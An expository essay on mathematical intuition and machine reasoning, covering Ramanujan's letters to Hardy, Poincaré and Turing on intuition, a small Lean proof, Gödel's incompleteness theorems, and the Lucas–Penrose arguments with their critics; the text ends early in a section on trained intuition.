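# Human intuition and machine reasoning in mathematics

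## What is meant by intuition and by formal reasoning

Mathematical intuition is the ability to judge that a statement is true, or that an approach will succeed, without first working through a proof. In formal reasoning, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a machine can check that it does. *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition* (Beccuti, 2024) describes much of mathematics since Euclid as an effort to extend formal reasoning and rely less on intuition. People have usually attributed intuition to humans and rule-following to machines. That division made sense while computers only calculated and checked, but it is harder to maintain now that trained AI systems find proofs of their own.

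The best-known case of knowing before proving began in January 1913, when Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust with no university education, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. His letters contained the bare statements of about 120 theorems. In one of them the endless fraction

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …)))

equals (√((5+√5)/2) − (√5+1)/2) · e^(2π/5). Both sides come to about 0.99814, which is encouraging and proves nothing. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, recalled that this formula and two others like it "defeated me completely". He believed them anyway, on the ground that if they were false "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

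Hardy proved two of Ramanujan's integrals, with more trouble than he had expected, and L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson proved the three formulas that he could not. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) takes this episode, and the years that Hardy and his collaborator J. E. Littlewood spent on Ramanujan's claims, as evidence that mathematicians valued proof because it was the only way to check intuition at scale.

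Ramanujan's intuitions needed checking. Of fifteen formulas that Hardy picked out as representative, one was false and one was misleading as stated; the rest were eventually verified. Ramanujan did much worse on prime numbers. Hardy wrote in his obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, that many of those results were simply wrong, because Ramanujan did not know the theory of functions of a complex variable, on which the subject rests. Ramanujan reached all his results, right and wrong, by what Hardy called "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" (induction here means generalising from numerical examples), and he could not explain the process coherently. One of his false statements was among his most fruitful, since it led to his joint work with Hardy on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

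### Three senses of one word

Hardy's reaction to the letter mixes different things that people call intuition. People arguing about whether machines have intuition often switch between these meanings.

In its most ambitious sense, intuition is insight, or seeing that a statement must be true simply by understanding it. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians have a faculty for this, similar to perception but directed at abstract objects. His chief evidence was the experience of the axioms of set theory "forcing themselves upon one as true". In practice, insight is limited. Hardy remarked that we may recognise directly that 5 or even 17 is prime, but that nobody can imagine a really large prime vividly enough to do the same, so only a proof will convince.

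Trained recognition is more ordinary. A problem reminds an expert of others that yielded to a certain method, or it looks false, and the expert may be unable to say which features prompted the thought. Hardy needed only "a single look" at the three formulas to know that their author was a mathematician of the highest class. In a comment on *Intuition and mathematics*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, a teacher of real analysis describes having to give students counterexamples to things that seem obviously true, and compares the years of practice that follow to training an extra sense.

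Intuition can also mean a rough estimate of plausibility, in which the mathematician weighs evidence at least half consciously and could give reasons. Ramanujan found his results on the divisibility of partition numbers by studying numerical examples. Hardy was also estimating when he decided that Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk, must be honest, reasoning that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. Hardy was comparing probabilities, and such judgements can in principle be scored against how things turn out. A claim to insight can't be scored this way, because a person who simply sees that something is true doesn't give a probability.

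Even a careful thinker may not keep the different senses of "intuition" apart. Gödel rejected several consequences of the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line, because he found them implausible. In *Intuitions of Three Kinds in Gödel's Views on the Continuum*, Burgess asks how much weight such judgments carry, and has to distinguish several senses of "intuition" before he can address the question. Gödel's judgments are strong evidence against the hypothesis if he perceived that the consequences were false, but much weaker evidence if he only found them surprising.

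### Poincaré and Turing

Henri Poincaré gave the contrast between logic and intuition its classic form in a lecture at the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians, *Du rôle de l'intuition et de la logique en mathématiques*. People usually read the version in Poincaré (1905), *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*. He sorted mathematicians into those guided by logic, such as Charles Méray, and those guided by intuition, such as Felix Klein. Méray spent several pages proving that an angle can be divided into equal parts, which nobody had doubted. Klein, asked whether a certain kind of function always exists on a given surface, imagined the surface made of metal and connected two of its points to a battery. He reasoned that current must flow and that its distribution defines the function. Poincaré thought this argument gave only "a kind of moral certainty".

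Poincaré was wary of intuition because it can mislead. Earlier mathematicians would have thought it obvious that every continuous curve has a tangent, but this is false. Poincaré's explanation is that we cannot picture a line without width. We imagine a narrow band, and we can always picture a straight band overlapping it slightly without crossing, so we conclude that a tangent exists. He therefore gave logic and intuition different roles. Logic alone gives certainty and is the instrument of proof, while "intuition is the instrument of invention". Someone who checks a proof line by line can confirm that each step is valid and still not know why it was taken, just as a spectator who knows only the rules of chess can confirm that each move is legal without knowing why the player made it.

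Poincaré held that proof also relies on intuition, so the two are not cleanly separated. His example was mathematical induction, the principle that if a theorem holds for 1, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. He denied that this principle can be derived from logic alone, and he called it the one intuition that cannot deceive us.

Alan Turing, who had given the first mathematical description of a general computing machine, treated mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity in his doctoral work, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Intuition consists of making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", and these are often but not always correct. His example is the judgement that every positive integer factorises into primes in just one way. A detailed argument for the same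 result also rests on intuitive judgements, but ones less open to criticism. Ingenuity is the skill of arranging propositions, and perhaps drawings, so that the argument needs only these safer judgements.

A formal logic, Turing went on, reduces the need for intuition by fixing in advance which steps are valid. Gödel's incompleteness theorem had shown that it cannot remove that need entirely. It can remove the need for ingenuity, because a machine can list every proof the rules allow until it reaches the required theorem, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". In a footnote, Turing set aside a further faculty that he called most important, the ability to tell interesting topics from dull ones.

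In a letter of about 1940, which Copeland prints in *The Mathematical Objection*, Turing wondered whether "inspiration" might be a better word than "intuition". His doubt was reasonable, because he and Poincaré used "intuition" differently. For Poincaré, intuition shows the traveller which of a thousand safe roads leads to the goal. For Turing, once a formal logic has fixed the permitted steps, ingenuity picks the useful ones, and intuition serves only to recognize truth. A person who denies that machines have intuition may therefore mean that they cannot see that an axiom is true, or that they cannot tell which permitted step is worth taking. These two claims need separate evidence.

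### Formal proof, informal proof and the checker

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules, precise enough for a machine to decide whether any step obeys them. A formal proof is a proof written out completely in such a system. The proofs mathematicians publish are almost always informal, written in ordinary prose with the routine steps left to the reader. Here is an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

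> Let m and n be even, so that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

The same argument looks like this in Lean, the most widely used proof checker, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
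  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The part before `by` is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", Nat is the type of natural numbers, and `hm` and `hn` are names for the two assumptions. The proof is the last three lines. The first uses the assumption about m to get a particular number a and the fact, named `ha`, that m = 2a. The second does the same for n, giving a number b. The third gives a + b as the number c that the theorem requires, then justifies it by substituting the two facts and applying `Nat.mul_add`, the law that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. The prose version used that law without stating it, but Lean rejects the proof if it is missing.

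Gangloff traces this style to the logician Gerhard Gentzen, who in 1935 gave each logical word rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it, and chose them to resemble the steps mathematicians already use. In the example, the `obtain` lines eliminate "there exists" and the last line introduces it. Lean turns the commands into a complete proof, which a small core program checks, so a fault in a command should not make Lean accept a false theorem.

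Formalising a proof can expose gaps that readers miss. Beccuti proves in prose that if p is smaller than q, then p² is smaller than q². He explains that "smaller" means some natural number c satisfies p + c = q. The argument reads well, but his formal version adds that c must be greater than zero. Without that condition, every number would be smaller than itself if zero counts as a natural number.

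On what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, agree that this is generally possible but deny that it explains much. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments mathematicians already accepted, so the match shows only that the logicians did this well, and that a mathematician's reasons for believing a theorem seldom include a formal proof of it. Defenders of the Standard View reply that it explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. Both sides can accept the narrower point that matters for machines: when a checker accepts a formal proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People must still judge whether that statement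 expresses the intended theorem.

### What "machine reasoning" covers

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe "AI" as a popular name for a broad spectrum of computer tools. "Machine reasoning" is an equally loose term, and in mathematics it covers at least three very different activities.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof. It is like Poincaré's chess spectator, who can confirm that every move is legal without knowing why the player made it.

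Blind search relies on what Turing called patience. Starting from the statement to prove, a program tries every possible chain of steps back towards the axioms until one reaches them. In theory, the program will find a proof if one exists, but the search can take far too long. If ten rules apply at each step and the shortest proof has twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about three thousand years. If no proof exists, the search may never end.

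*Intuition and mathematics* discusses an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A general-purpose solver is given the task, encoded in logical symbols, of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Such programs try arrangements for an exponential number of steps, whereas a person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. One commenter objected that a standard optimisation method would also detect the impossibility quickly. The objection is fair, and it shows that the difficulty lies in recognising the puzzle as a counting problem, which a blind search cannot do.

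A learned prover is an AI system trained, on examples or by trial and error, to produce proofs. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, compares it to a miner with maps (papers and databases of known results), tools (Lean for checking, Python for experiment) and a brain (a large language model with billions of learned parameters). He locates the system's "internalized mathematical intuition", its sense of where to dig, in the brain. He reports that AI systems now surpass the best human mathematicians at proving and validating results. One system can combine all three kinds of machine reasoning, with the learned part proposing steps, a search trying many of them and the checker rejecting those that fail.

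The old contrast between human intuition and mechanical logic describes proof checkers and blind search well enough, but it fits learned provers badly. Nobody wrote down the rule by which a learned prover prefers one step to another. The preference comes before any proof exists and is often but not invariably right, which is close to Turing's description of intuition, apart from his word "conscious". The prover is still a computer following fixed rules, but those are rules for doing arithmetic on its parameters, not rules of inference, so it can follow them perfectly and still guess wrong about a theorem.

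Gangloff's more substantial objection is that current systems recombine and search among moves they have already learned, and would not have come up with Turing's idea of describing mathematically how a human clerk calculates. He admits that he infers this from a pattern in the results so far. Even if he is right, his argument applies to inventing new kinds of object, not to trained recognition. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney who worked with the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *Human intuition and machine reasoning* that, for him, "the model was providing intuition".

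Whether the word "intuition" is deserved depends on three questions. The first is whether intuition, in any of its senses, is a distinct and reliable way to gain mathematical knowledge or only a source of good guesses that still need proof. It would be the former if people could see truths that no machine can prove. The second is how experience shapes intuition. Poincaré thought that "the mathematician is born, not made", but the analysis teacher with the counterexamples disagrees. The third is whether, if intuition comes mostly from experience, a machine that relies on something like it, trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, would improve on what human mathematicians do.

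## Whether people can see truths that no machine can prove

The boldest claim for mathematical intuition is that it lets people see truths that no machine can prove. Intuition here means seeing that a statement must be true, and the claim rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine, and the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later rebuilt the argument twice. If either of them is right, no amount of training or computing power can give a machine everything a mathematician has. Both men's arguments concern what minds and machines could do given unlimited time, so they have to be judged on their reasoning, not on which problems AI has solved.

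### Gödel's two theorems

Let F be a formal system that can express addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for counting, adding, multiplying and mathematical induction. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1.

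Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic that F cannot prove if F is consistent.

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers. For any particular x and y, a machine can check by calculation whether y is the code of a proof in F of formula number x.
2. Write a formula D(x), with a gap at x, that means: "Put the number x into the gap of formula number x. The result has no proof in F."
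3. D(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code number, d. Put d into its gap. The resulting sentence, D(d), means that the formula made by putting d into the gap of formula number d has no proof in F. But that formula is D(d). Call this sentence G(F). It means that G(F) has no proof in F.
4. Suppose F did prove G(F). The proof would have a code number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G(F). F would then also prove that G(F) has a proof, which is the negation of G(F), and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F.
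5. That G(F) has no proof in F is exactly what G(F) means. So if F is consistent, G(F) is true.

The part of the first incompleteness theorem that matters here is that F cannot prove G(F) if F is consistent. Gödel also showed that F cannot prove the negation of G(F), but he had to assume slightly more than consistency, since a consistent system with a false axiom might prove false statements. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent.

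G(F) amounts to the claim that a program searching through all the proofs in F for a proof of G(F) will never stop. Penrose calls any claim that a particular computation never stops a P-sentence, and many ordinary conjectures take this form. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, amounts to the claim that a program searching the even numbers for a counterexample will never stop.

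The second theorem follows because steps 4 and 5 are elementary reasoning about numbers, which F can carry out. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. Then F proves that Con(F) implies G(F). If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F) in one more step, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The Stanford logician Feferman (1995) states in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that PA proves that Con(F) implies G(F), and that the converse is trivial.

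PA cannot prove its own consistency, Con(PA), but second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of whole numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic can in turn prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) quotes Gödel's remark that such sentences are "not at all absolutely undecidable". Gödel proved that every consistent machine misses some truth, but for any single truth there is a machine that proves it, if only trivially by having that truth as an axiom.

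### Lucas's argument

The argument that Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, put forward goes as follows.

1. A machine works by a fixed and finite set of rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If the machine is a complete model of a human mind, it can do simple arithmetic and it is consistent.
3. F then has a Gödel sentence G(F), which the machine cannot produce as true.
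4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the person can do something the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. None of this depended on which machine it was, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas thought of this as a game in which "the mind always has the last word". The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, produces a definite machine, and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence as an axiom, but the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences endlessly by rule has one, because a finite rule still describes it.

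Turing pointed out in 1950 that a person who wins this game beats only one machine at a time, and that some other machine could have done as well. Lucas accepted this but thought it beside the point, because he wanted to show that minds and machines differ, and a single difference, even a trivial one, is enough for that. In a retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he could have used a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but that Gödel's theorem also raises questions of truth.

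The weak point in the argument is the claim that a person can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F proves that as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, and most critics since have made some form of it.

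It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege built a system of logic and set theory from axioms that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. If someone had trusted the system before then, written down its Gödel sentence and declared it true, they would have been wrong, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence.

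Koellner gives an example that doesn't depend on hindsight, the system formed by adding the Riemann hypothesis to PA as an axiom. The logician Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can take the form of a P-sentence, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could say whether the system was consistent. Any unsolved problem of the same form would work just as well. A mind that could tell whether any given system was consistent could also tell whether any given P-sentence was true. No machine can do this, so anyone who assumes that people can has assumed the conclusion.

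Lucas anticipated this difficulty and gave several replies. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent in this sense. An inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people refuse to assert just anything, and they withdraw one half of a contradiction when they notice it. He also considered a machine with a hidden inconsistency and a rule that stops it whenever it is about to produce a contradiction. He rejected it as irrational, since it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another only because of the conclusion. To the objection that nobody can prove their own consistency, he replied that Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof inside the system. He argued that a mind may have good informal reasons to think itself consistent,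 and that it must assume so in order to think at all.

These replies make it reasonable for people to believe that they are broadly consistent, but the argument requires them to know that a particular formal system F is consistent, and F may be as complicated as a brain. This requirement is easy to miss in Lucas's game because the mechanist has to present a specific machine with an implied guarantee that it is consistent. A mechanist can hold that some machine matches the human mind without knowing which one.

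The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), would not let "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" settle the question. A sentence named after him applies the same trick to Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas lacks a mental power that the rest of us have.

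### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose learned Gödel's theorem in a Cambridge lecture course in 1952–53. By his own account, he had nearly believed that machines could think, and the theorem turned him against the idea. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he made much the same argument as Lucas, but about mathematicians as a community, and concluded that the brain must rely on physical processes that no computer can simulate. The book drew the same objections as Lucas's argument. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he restated his argument for computer programs, in a form short enough to give in full.

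Suppose that A is a program for detecting computations that never stop. A takes the code number of a program and an input for that program. It is sound, meaning that it halts only if the program would run forever on that input, but A may itself run forever without reaching a verdict. Using the same number n as both the program and the input gives a procedure with one input, which is itself a program with some code number k. Running program k on input k is the same computation as running A to check whether program k runs forever on k. If this computation halted, A would be reporting that it never halts, and A would be wrong. So it runs forever, and A never reports that fact. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore conclude that program k runs forever on input k, which A cannot establish.

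Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by "a knowably sound algorithm", and his critics grant this. But some sound system F might still capture our powers of reasoning. The philosopher Chalmers (1995) argued in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that, if so, we should expect to be unable to tell that F is sound, and that this would not be paradoxical.

Penrose thought this possibility absurd. If F consists of axioms and rules of inference, he argued, we must find each axiom obviously true and each rule obviously valid, since we would hardly rely on rules we thought dubious. F would therefore be sound. Chalmers replied that F need not be stated as axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain or, much like today's learned provers, a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. A general result of logic guarantees that some set of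 axioms and rules has the same output, but those rules may be as complicated as the network, and nobody could tell by inspection that they were valid.

In reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) agreed that such an algorithm was logically possible but called it far-fetched, because it would have to handle mathematics well beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and nothing in our ancestors' lives would have selected for that ability. He thought it no more likely that AI researchers would build one deliberately. This judgement of plausibility now looks weak. Systems trained on mathematical text and checked proofs have since proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not. None is known to capture all of human mathematical reasoning, but it is no longer surprising that a procedure nobody understands can be very good at mathematics.

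*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed and Chalmers thought much better than the first. It is meant to work without inspecting F. In this argument, "I am F" means that F contains all the methods of mathematical proof available to people.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
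3. Then the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, from the supposition that I am F, that G(F′) is true. Whatever I can work out from that supposition is exactly what F′ was meant to prove.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other system.

Here I can infer that F is sound from my confidence in my own reasoning and the supposition that F is that reasoning, without having to examine F.

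Chalmers traced the fault to that confidence in one's own consistency. With Daryl McCullough's help, he showed that it leads to a contradiction without any mention of machines. His argument concerns a reasoner that always knows what it believes, knows that it draws the obvious consequences of its beliefs, and can do arithmetic. Gödel's method gives a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If the reasoner believed H, it would believe that it believed H. It would also believe that it did not believe H, since that is what H means, so it would be inconsistent. The reasoner can follow this argument, so it knows that if it is consistent, it doesn't believe H, and H is therefore true. If it is also certain that it is consistent, it concludes that H is true. It then believes H, which makes it inconsistent.

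Penrose answered that a reasoner has to be careful about the kind of statement it pronounces on. He imagined a being that pronounces only on P-sentences, which claim that some computation never stops, and always gets them right. The being can be privately aware that it always gets them right without contradiction. Because it is not a computer, "I do not believe this sentence" is not a P-sentence, so the being never has to rule on it. This shows that self-trust need not be contradictory. But a computer that judged P-sentences could not avoid the contradiction in this way, because for a computer the troublesome sentence is a P-sentence. So we can be certain of our own soundness only if we are not computers. If we are computers, we have well-founded confidence instead. Penrose thought that the whole point of proof is to produce belief, so mathematicians must trust their methods. They do, but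 Frege also trusted his, and his system turned out to be inconsistent.

Making the argument exact takes unusual tools, because "I am F" involves truth and provability, and the argument then applies both notions to statements that contain them. In a companion paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructed a system that allows this without paradox, and he did not find that the argument succeeds there. Feferman was convinced, like Penrose, that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument in the earlier chapters did nothing to strengthen that view.

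### Gödel's either-or

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle, or both.

Let K be everything that an idealised human mind could prove, and assume that everything in K is true. Suppose that some machine's output is exactly K. Since K contains only truths, it is consistent, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem there is a truth outside K. The negation of that truth is false, so it is outside K too. Therefore, if a machine can prove exactly what the mind can, there is a question that the mind can never answer.

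Gödel believed that the mind does surpass every machine and that no such unanswerable question exists. He did not think he had proved this, but he hoped a proof would come once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He did think he had proved that nobody can consistently claim both to see with certainty that all the axioms in one definite set are correct and that those axioms contain all of mathematics. Whoever sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. So if a machine were equivalent to the mind, we could not recognise that it was correct. Paul Benacerraf made a similar suggestion in 1967, in his critique of Lucas.

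Koellner formalised this reasoning. To be generous to Lucas and Penrose, he assumed that the idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. He also assumed that the mind draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's either-or statement in this framework in the 1980s. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also worked out what the same assumptions imply for three claims about minds and machines.

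| Claim | Result under these assumptions |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | No contradiction (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | No contradiction (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the mind knows that it does this | Contradiction (Reinhardt) |

You can know that somebody in a crowd has the winning ticket without knowing who. In the same way, the mind could be a machine, and even know that it is one, without being able to know which machine it is. Lucas and Penrose have a good argument against the last claim in the table, but they took it to refute the first. Proving that the mind is not a machine would take stronger assumptions, and it's hard to think of any that a mechanist would have to accept.

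The question may also not be well posed. Koellner came to doubt the idea of an idealised mind, which is unlike any actual person's. The logician George Boolos objected that it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine, and that even if a machine could represent a mind, how it would do so would remain an open question.

### Adding consistency statements one after another

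If F cannot prove Con(F), one can add Con(F) as an axiom. Turing's 1938 thesis work, introduced in the first section, studies what happens when one repeats this step indefinitely. The process starts with PA, called L₀. Adding Con(L₀) as an axiom gives L₁, adding Con(L₁) gives L₂, and so on. The axioms of all the finite stages are then combined into one system, L_ω. This system still doesn't prove its own consistency, so one adds Con(L_ω) and continues. The stages are labelled with ordinals, which continue the count after an infinite sequence.

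Turing proved that every true P-sentence has a proof at some stage of a sequence like this, and the stage can be as early as the one just after L_ω. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, it has a proof that uses only PA and consistency statements. At first, this looks like a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The problem is how to specify L_ω. A machine can't hold infinitely many axioms, so it needs a program that lists the earlier stages, and different programs can list the same stages. Turing's method, adapted to Goldbach's conjecture, uses a program that lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while checking the even numbers from 4 up. If it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it stops counting and lists the stage that comes after the one it is defining. Let L be the system this program defines, and let L⁺ be the next stage, which is L together with the axiom Con(L).

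If Goldbach's conjecture were false, the program would put L⁺ into L, so L would contain Con(L). By the second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So if the conjecture is false, L is inconsistent, and PA can prove this implication. Since L⁺ has the axiom that L is consistent, L⁺ proves the conjecture. The proof is a few lines long and uses no facts about primes beyond their definition.

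It is also useless, because L⁺ is trustworthy only if the program lists 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, and it does so only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Anyone who could recognise that the program does this would already know the answer. Recognising that we should accept the system is therefore as hard as the original problem of finding a proof. Turing attributed this recognition to intuition. He noted that in one version of his scheme, intuition is needed only to judge that certain statements about numbers are true.

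Feferman extended the work in 1962. He showed that adding consistency statements is not enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. He also showed that if each stage instead adds a stronger principle, roughly that whatever the previous system proves is true, then every truth of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in the sequence. However, no algorithm fixed in advance can describe all the stages correctly.

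This is the most precise sense in which mathematics needs insight, or something in its place. But people may not have enough insight. Nobody has shown that they can recognise every program that defines a proper stage, and they presumably fail on sufficiently complicated ones. A machine could also make such choices, by rule or by a trained guess, and it would sometimes choose badly.

### Perceiving sets

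The need to choose axioms is greatest in set theory, where Gödel made his strongest claim for insight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, he regarded mathematics as a science that describes an objective truth. In the 1964 version of his essay on the continuum hypothesis, he compared our insight into sets with sense perception. He saw no reason to trust it less than our senses, though he did not think it was infallible or gave immediate knowledge. He thought that insight, like sight, supplies something from which we form our ideas of the objects, and that we can correct and extend those ideas.

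The feeling that the axioms of set theory are simply true, which Gödel later relied on, evidently did not always persuade him. Feferman quotes a 1933 lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms, if we take them as meaningful statements, presuppose a kind of Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Paul Cohen, who proved in 1963 that the usual axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, declared himself a formalist about sets in 1967, meaning that he did not take the axioms to describe objects at all. When people who know the subject this well disagree, it is difficult to tell whether someone perceives that an axiom is true or is only convinced of it.

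Gödel also described another way to support an axiom. An axiom might have so many checkable consequences, and throw so much light on a field, that mathematicians would have to accept it as physicists accept a well-established theory, whether or not it seemed evident. Set theorists have since argued this way for axioms asserting that extremely large infinite sets exist. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin showed that such axioms settle a family of old questions about sets of points on the line that the usual axioms leave open, such as whether every set definable in a certain way has a well-defined length. The answers fit together well. Gödel had hoped that axioms of this kind would decide the continuum hypothesis, but Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the known ones could not.

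Arguments from consequences matter to the comparison with machines because anyone can examine them. If a proposed axiom implies a P-sentence and a computer finds a counterexample, the axiom is refuted. If it yields a short proof of a result that previously needed a long one, that counts in its favour. Somebody still has to judge which consequences are welcome, and intuition may well play a part there, as trained recognition or a rough estimate. But nothing in the process requires a faculty that a machine could not have, and whoever carries it out may make mistakes.

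### Machines that may be wrong

Lucas had discussed a machine of this kind, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers. It would adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but would never lead to a contradiction. He also held that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results".

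The objection about false axioms is sound, but it applies to people as well. A very simple program shows that the general claim is too hasty. When asked whether some computation runs forever, the program immediately answers yes and then starts running the computation. If the computation ever stops, the program changes its answer to no. It changes its answer at most once per question, and its final answer is always right, including about G(F) for every consistent F. For Frege's system, it would have answered yes, then changed its answer to no when it reached the contradiction.

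Putnam studied machines of this kind in 1965. Gödel's theorem, on which Lucas's argument relies, doesn't limit them because it applies only to a consistent list of statements that a machine can print. A machine can print everything this program ever asserts, but that list contains errors. The statements the program never takes back are all true, but no machine can list them, because none can determine which answers are final.

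The program doesn't reason like a mathematician, since it answers yes to every question and then waits to see whether the answer needs correcting. But it does answer a question that Penrose thought was awkward for his opponents. He argued that mathematicians' errors don't matter because they can be corrected, and that what matters is the ideal standard by which we correct them. He asked how computers could strive towards an ideal that lies beyond computation. They can do so by guessing and correcting, although at no stage is it certain that they have reached the ideal. Human mathematicians seem to have the same limitation.

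Turing addressed this question before Lucas or Penrose wrote about it. In a February 1947 lecture on the electronic computer he was designing, published in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he considered an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the task must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to decide any given formula eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of none, and we should forgive its mistakes as we forgive those mathematicians make when they try new techniques. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. He added that several theorems establish almost exactly that, but they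 don't establish how much intelligence a machine may show if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

Learned provers produce wrong proofs as well as right ones when they work in prose. When Lean checks their work, the accepted results are all theorems of one formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system. If Lean's axioms are consistent, no accepted proof will establish that they are. The same limit applies to a mathematician who uses Lean, because it comes from the axioms. Both the prover and the mathematician can write down the missing consistency statement, give informal reasons for believing it, and work in a stronger system that includes it. In doing so, either may adopt an axiom that turns out to be false.

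## How experience builds a mathematician's intuition

Mathematicians often judge within moments that a certain method will solve a problem, or that a claim looks wrong. They do this far more often than they choose a new axiom. This kind of intuition is recognition trained by practice, much of it unsuccessful.

### From worked examples to recognition

A chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares left. Most beginners asked to cover them with 31 dominoes, each lying on two neighbouring squares, try one arrangement after another and always end up with squares they can't cover. A teacher might suggest looking at the colours. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work.

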